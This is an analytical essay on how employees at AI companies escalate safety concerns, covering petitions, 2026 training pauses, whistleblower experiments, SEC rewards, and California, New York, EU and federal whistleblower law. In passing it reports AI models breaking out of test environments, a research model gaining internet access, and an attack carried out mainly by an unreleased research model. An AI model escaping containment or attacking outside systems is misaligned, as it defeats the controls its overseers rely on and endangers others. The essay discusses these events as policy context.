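At Meta, staff in several departments warned that the company's chatbots could have sexual conversations with children, The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025. People familiar with the discussions said that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits. Meta denied this and called the newspaper's tests of the chatbots contrived. After the Journal shared its findings, the company stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main chatbot for sexual role-play. Publicity, rather than the staff's earlier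 warnings, seems to have prompted the change.

CNN reported in January 2026 that Elon Musk had objected internally to restrictions on xAI's image generator, and that three members of the company's small safety team had left around that time. It is unclear whether they left because of the dispute. Users had been using the generator to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. xAI tightened the restrictions that month, after several governments had threatened action or opened inquiries.

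None of these accounts describes a board or board committee considering the staff's objections. Board review might not have made much difference at Meta and xAI, given how much power their founders have.

### The petition

Staff who act together are harder to punish. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. "Pacing" roughly means keeping AI development slow enough for safety work to keep up, and Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with the term. Wang was dismissed, but no public evidence links her dismissal to the petition.

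If a company were willing to fire five of the 394 signatories at random, each would face about a 1.3% chance of being fired, while a lone objector has no such protection. Directors can also learn from a petition how widespread a worry is, which they can't learn from one memo, and the petition reaches them without passing through a compliance office.

A petition can express a general demand to slow down, but it is a poor way to raise a detailed concern, such as a problem with a particular test. Most signatories won't have seen the evidence themselves, and some will sign because their friends have.

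Nearly everyone at OpenAI, then a much smaller company, signed the letter that brought Altman back in 2023, and Microsoft's job offers made their threat to leave credible. When a petition carries no such threat, executives can acknowledge it without changing anything.

### What caused the pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times in 2026. The table lists the reason each company gave alongside the outside pressure at the time.

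| Slowdown | Company's stated reason | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some evaluations, summer | Time to add monitoring and safeguards | Publicity about models breaking out of tests |
| OpenAI slows training, 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | A letter from dozens of members of Congress on 10 August |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | State investigations and further demands from Congress |
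| Anthropic delays the main training of a recent model, date not given | Time to improve security | Not known |

Incidents most likely caused the first three. Each followed within weeks of a model getting out of its test environment, and the companies gave that as a reason at the time. Two OpenAI employees had asked for better monitoring months before the attack and got nothing, but the company added monitors soon after it.

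Test results also mattered in August, when OpenAI slowed down as Astra seemed to be approaching the Preparedness Framework's threshold for critical hacking abilities. Staff had influence here that petitions would not show, because somebody had to run the tests and report the results honestly. Having a rule written in advance probably made the report much harder to ignore. But the rule was incomplete, as Not For Private Gain found that the framework still had no safeguards worked out for a model that crossed the threshold. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the slowdown.

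OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding it, and says that research leaders for each type of risk report to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The article gives a sensible argument for spreading the work across existing teams, since engineers can carry on without acting on a central team's warnings. But risk staff on the teams building a model are also closer to the managers who want to release it.

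Outsiders added pressure, but their effect is difficult to measure because the same incidents had alarmed everyone. Outsiders can also make requests based on outdated information. The House Democrats' letter of 29 October asked OpenAI to continue its pause until there was independent oversight. According to OpenAI's later account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the September pause had ended four weeks earlier.

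The case that staff influenced AI companies is stronger for promises than for pauses. On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who forfeited equity by leaving, announced his resignation in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Four days later, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to OpenAI. The timing suggests that Coxon's posts may have prompted the promise, but METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had appeared only two weeks earlier, and critics had already complained about how little access OpenAI gave its investigators.

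Anthropic's training delay is the only slowdown in the table that the company involved hasn't tied to an incident. A spokesperson told Mills (2026) about it for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, but didn't name the model or say how long the delay lasted. Staff may have asked for it, or executives may have wanted it anyway. Anthropic's alignment lead and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, both said publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. When leaders and safety staff agree like this, staff may get a delay without having to bypass their managers.

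### What staff were saying in November

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

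A journalist found these anonymous sources, and worried people are more likely to talk, so they may not be representative. But their accounts suggest that the disagreement has grown since the spring, when two people were emailing executives about monitoring. They also show that the staff don't agree on what to do, so there is no single staff position for a board to adopt.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company.

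One proposal the employees were debating was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and never release them. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this, since it was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI had never released. The proposal would also weaken the SSC, because without a planned release, there is no launch date at which the committee has to hear the staff's objections.

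## What do law, contracts and money do for the person who reports?

Laws can penalize employers for punishing someone who gives a warning, and a reward can make up for some of what that person loses. Experiments suggest that both lead more people to report, but legal protection can also make investigators take reports less seriously.

### Protection in the laboratory

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) is the revised account of an experiment first described in 2017. It tested protection on 648 people at the University of Hamburg, nearly all of them students. Each group of four had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, in which case the bystander lost up to 70. The employee could then ask the prosecutor to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer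 paid a fine of 60 points. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee. About half the employees were less productive than a replacement would be, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they had reported anything.

In one version of the game, employees had no protection. In another, the employer could not dismiss anyone who had asked for an investigation.

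| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| More productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 14% | 38% |
| Less productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
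| Wrongdoing that stayed hidden | 29% | 38% |

Protection produced many more true reports, yet more wrongdoing stayed hidden because prosecutors ignored a third of the reports. The scoring explains part of this. Investigating an innocent employer cost a prosecutor 20 points, while investigating a guilty one saved 10. If p is the chance that the employer is guilty, investigating pays only when

10p > 20(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

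Without protection, 71% of reports were true, compared with 58% with protection. A prosecutor who cared only about points should therefore have investigated every report made without protection and none made with it.

But baseless reports don't fully explain why prosecutors left some reports uninvestigated. In another version of the experiment, employees gained protection only if an investigation confirmed the wrongdoing. This rule removed most of the baseless reports, and 76% of the remaining reports were true, a higher share than without any protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of the reports made under this rule. Mechtenberg and colleagues think that prosecutors may underrate reports when protection exists. Directors could likewise underrate a report from a researcher who writes to them shortly before job cuts.

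Protection would probably attract fewer baseless reports in real life than in the game, where employees lost nothing by raising a false alarm. A real employee who raises one can damage her reputation and find it harder to get another job. Mechtenberg and colleagues also ran the game with employers who gained nothing by replacing their less productive employees. This version is closer to an AI company, which seldom wants to dismiss a capable researcher unless she causes problems for it. Without protection, these employers dismissed 77% of the less productive employees who reported and only 18% of those who kept quiet. Protection roughly doubled reports of real wrongdoing among these employees, from 48% to 95%.

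### Paying people to report

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) studied rewards for whistleblowing with 471 participants in California. Small teams first solved problems together to build some loyalty. A manager could then break the law, which earned money for the whole team and took money from six members of the public. Employees decided in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost an employee 5 units, and in some groups it also earned a reward of 10.

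The researchers also varied whether members of the public in each group could see that the manager's behaviour cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table shows the share of employees who were willing to report.

| What the public could do | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither see the harm nor judge the whistleblower | 19% | 59% |
| Judge the whistleblower, but not see the harm | 9% | 40% |
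| See the harm, but not judge the whistleblower | 23% | 21% |
| See the harm and judge the whistleblower | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised willingness to report by about 36 percentage points when the public couldn't see the harm, and by 21 points when it could. The prospect of public judgement lowered willingness by about 16 points when the harm was hidden and raised it by about 16 points when the harm was visible. That increase came entirely from groups with a reward. Each figure in the table is based on only about 26 employees, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

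The public cannot see the danger in an unreleased model. If the same pattern holds, a researcher who expects publicity may be less willing to speak before a launch, when confidentiality will matter most to her. After a visible incident such as the Hugging Face attack, publicity might encourage her to speak.

Employees in this experiment could report only real wrongdoing, so it can't show whether rewards also attract baseless claims. Its results agree with some evidence from real companies. Butler and colleagues cite a finding by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that employees exposed 41% of frauds in industries where a US law on fraud against the government offered them a reward, and 14% in other industries.

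The best-known reward programme belongs to the SEC, the US financial regulator. When a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, an average of about $1.25 million. It received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those 12,000, it made roughly one award for every 310 tips. This is only a rough guide to the odds, because awards often relate to tips from earlier years.

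The total the SEC awards to whistleblowers varies widely from year to year. Outten & Golden (2026) noted that the SEC had awarded $255 million the year before. Awards more than doubled again in fiscal year 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). But WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports a continued decline in enforcement that year, with only 348 actions and about $1.1 billion obtained. Smaller penalties will eventually reduce whistleblower awards.

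The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, so they get nothing when it collects none. This happened in one 2025 case to a whistleblower who had helped the SEC considerably. Someone who warns that a lawful launch is dangerous would get no award either, because a lawful launch brings no penalty. The SEC also refuses awards to people who never sent it their information, although it may pay more to those who also used their company's internal channels.

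European countries have been more reluctant to pay whistleblowers. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, reviewed the economic research and found that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. In AI safety disputes, someone would also have to decide whether to pay for a warning about a launch that then passed without incident.

### A letter to the directors

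Suppose the hypothetical researcher whose cyberattack tests ended early writes only to the company's directors. The executive has broken no law or company rule. A law against retaliation helps the researcher only if it covers reports that concern a lawful danger and go only to directors.

| Law | Covers a lawful danger | Covers a letter to directors only |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic, for risk staff | Probably |
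| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | No | Probably |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes | Probably |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | No, but more dangers may be unlawful | Probably |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No | Probably |
| Dodd-Frank Act | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | Probably |

### California

SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its special protection for whistleblowers covers only people in California whose job includes assessing or managing risk, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a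 catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The researcher tests models for dangerous abilities, so the law almost certainly covers her job. It is less certain that it covers the subject of her report. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously, but she was testing whether the model could help a human attacker. The law probably protects her if she can argue that the model might carry out most of a billion-dollar attack by itself, but probably not if she argues only that it would make ordinary criminals somewhat more effective.

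The law protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and colleagues on the risk staff who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't mention directors, but a company's board has authority over everyone who works there, so a letter to the board should count. At OpenAI, however, the SSC belongs to the Foundation, not the company, so its authority over a company employee is less direct. She could remove most of this doubt by sending her manager a copy.

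SB 53 also requires larger developers to let risk staff report anonymously inside the company and to send the reporter monthly updates. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. The directors will therefore eventually hear about a report even if the compliance office closes it, though perhaps only after a disputed launch.

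An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere researcher with weak evidence could therefore use the channel without being protected.

Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published in *The San Francisco Public Press*, that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. This criticism has some merit. In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold described the bill in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* as protecting disclosures by AI employees about "critical risks". The final law's special protection leaves out, for example, an engineer who maintains servers and notices that nobody is monitoring a dangerous test. People outside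 the safety team do see such things, as Ed Pierson did when he managed production at Boeing and warned the company about its factory.

Still, "illusion" is too strong, because before SB 53, California's general whistleblower law did not protect even risk staff who warned about a danger that broke no law.

That older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers all employees in the state who report a violation of law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. It applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which is important for safety staff. It also forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes may report.

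SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. Breaking the framework therefore violates the law, and any employee in California can report it under section 1102.5. If the company's framework had promised to complete the cyberattack tests, the researcher's objection would have been a protected report rather than a disagreement.

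This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Bullock and Arnold, commenting on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warned that protecting only reports of company-policy violations would "perversely discourage companies from adopting strong internal policies". SB 53 partly avoids this problem by also protecting warnings of danger, but only when they come from risk staff and the danger is above the catastrophic threshold.

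### New York and Europe

The researcher would be better off in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about something she reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She doesn't have to work on risk or show that 50 people might die. "Supervisor" includes people with managerial authority to correct the problem. Directors probably qualify, though a company could argue that they only oversee the managers.

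Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, but Bullock and Arnold cite an Illinois law that also protects good-faith warnings about such dangers. They point out that federal law has long protected railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith. Nuclear workers are also protected when they report a safety concern only to their employer. Protecting people who warn of danger without alleging a crime is therefore not very unusual, but AI companies employ most of their safety staff in places where the general law doesn't protect such warnings.

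New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but it requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents instead of SB 53's 15 days. More detailed frameworks may give staff more written promises to hold the company to.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. It was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, for employees with contracts under EU law. It protects employees who report internally, even if they haven't gone to a regulator first. It also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful.

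In Europe, the researcher's complaint might concern a breach of the law, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply, recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Her company had planned three weeks and stopped after nine days. Missing a recommended minimum isn't automatically a breach, but she could reasonably argue that the company hadn't assessed the risk properly.

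Companies that sign the code also promise not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. This promise doesn't cover a letter to the directors, although signatories separately promise to let staff challenge decisions about risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, and Meta has declined. Most safety researchers at these companies presumably have American contracts, so the directive won't help them.

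Even when the law is on the employee's side, getting a result can take years. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention Brigitte Heinisch, a German nurse whose employer dismissed her after she truthfully reported problems at a home for elderly people. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

### The cost of telling only the company

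US financial law treats internal reporters inconsistently. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. He had not told the SEC when the company dismissed him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

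Dodd-Frank offers double back pay and lets the employee go straight to a federal court. An employee who trusts her company enough to report only to its board gives up both advantages, which she would keep by also writing to the SEC the same day. The rule therefore also works against companies that want to hear about problems first.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at listed companies who report suspected fraud internally, even if they tell no one outside the company. Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of the bank UBS, and told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew it. UBS dismissed him in 2012. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he had to show that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that UBS intended to retaliate. UBS could then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have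 dismissed him anyway.

That rule is valuable to an employee whose company gives another reason for firing her, such as how she handled confidential information. But the protection can be slow. Murray won before a jury in 2017, and an appeals court set the verdict aside for a second time in 2025. Many people don't get that far. The US Department of Labor, which receives complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and many other whistleblower laws, dismissed 56% of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to figures cited by Mechtenberg and colleagues.

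Neither Act would protect the researcher's letter, because she isn't alleging fraud. If the company had told investors that it had completed the tests, she could report a suspected fraud to the SEC under Dodd-Frank. If the company was also listed, as Alphabet and Meta are, she could report it to the directors under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### The bills in Congress

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues, who call it the strongest proposal so far, say that it covers internal and external reports and requires only a reasonable belief. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblowers' disputes into private arbitration, where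 the public and other staff would learn little about them.

This bill would suit the researcher's letter better than SB 53 does, because she wouldn't need to predict a catastrophe. She would still have to describe a specific danger, which is difficult when her complaint is that the tests for danger weren't finished. Courts have interpreted the same words in the law that protects federal employees. Teresa Chambers lost her job as head of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In her case, a federal appeals court said in 2008 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. The researcher could say a lot about the timing and seriousness of the harm but little about its likelihood, so she should describe whatever the completed tests and earlier models suggest about the missing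 tests.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a broad bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues praise this draft with more reservations, and think that all three proposals leave gaps.

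None of this protected anyone yet when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate version was still the one from its armed services committee. A new text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, so Congress had not finished with it by then. Grassley and Coons's amendment can become law through this bill only if the final text includes it.

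### Contracts that forbid criticism

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Someone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Unlike an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, a non-disparagement agreement like this one can forbid even opinions based on public information.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. After the press reported on the terms, OpenAI backed down. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. That may well be true, but a threat like this works best when the company never has to carry it out, because people sign, keep their shares and say nothing.

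In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

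Contract terms that apply after an employee leaves can weaken her position while she is still employed. An executive who rejects a researcher's warning risks her resigning and explaining why. If explaining would cost her $2 million, that risk is smaller, and the directors have less reason to act quickly.

SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop risk staff from making the disclosures it protects, so a company couldn't use one to block such a disclosure to the Attorney General. But the law doesn't give them a right to criticise the company in public.

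### Shares that haven't vested

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which normally vest (become the employee's property) in stages over several years. An employee who leaves loses any that haven't vested. Kokotajlo was unusual because he risked losing shares that had already vested.

Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up the equity made his warning more credible, since he was clearly not saying what would make him richer. He still held equity in OpenAI, a competitor, but his warning criticised both companies. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later.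 His warning was therefore about the direction of the industry, and did not identify a particular decision for Anthropic's board to reverse.

Most people who escalate a concern want to keep their jobs. In most of the United States, employment is "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss someone at any time and for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. The researcher would normally lose her unvested shares too if an executive dismissed her.

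This can be worth far more than her salary. Suppose she joined with $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. A year later, $3 million worth has yet to vest, and then the share price triples, so she has $9 million to lose. A new employer might offer her another $4 million over four years, or $3 million over the next three. Dismissal would therefore cost her about $6 million. Even if the chance of dismissal is only 10%, her expected loss from writing to the board is

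10% × ($9 million − $3 million) = $600,000.

If she has a one-in-six chance of changing the decision, as in the earlier example with a gatekeeper, she would have to value the change at $3.6 million for the risk to be worth taking. Staff have more to lose the faster their company grows, and they may also have the most to warn about when it is growing fast.

Shares can also encourage people to speak up. If a disaster would ruin the company, someone with $9 million of unvested shares has a good reason to help prevent it. But this incentive is weak when most of the harm would fall on the public, or when the danger is several years away and she can sell before then.

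Retaliation laws might compensate her for lost shares, but she would have to win her case first, and she and the company could disagree about what the shares would have been worth. A manager who decides the size of her next share grant can also punish her without dismissing her, by making the grant smaller, and then nobody has to explain why she left.

A company could reduce the fear of dismissal by changing its share agreements. If it dismissed someone who had recently escalated a safety concern, their shares would keep vesting until an independent director had reviewed the decision. In the example, the researcher's shares vest at $250,000 a month, so a two-month review would cost the company $500,000 in shares. That is a lot for one employee, but it would give the company a reason to finish the review quickly.
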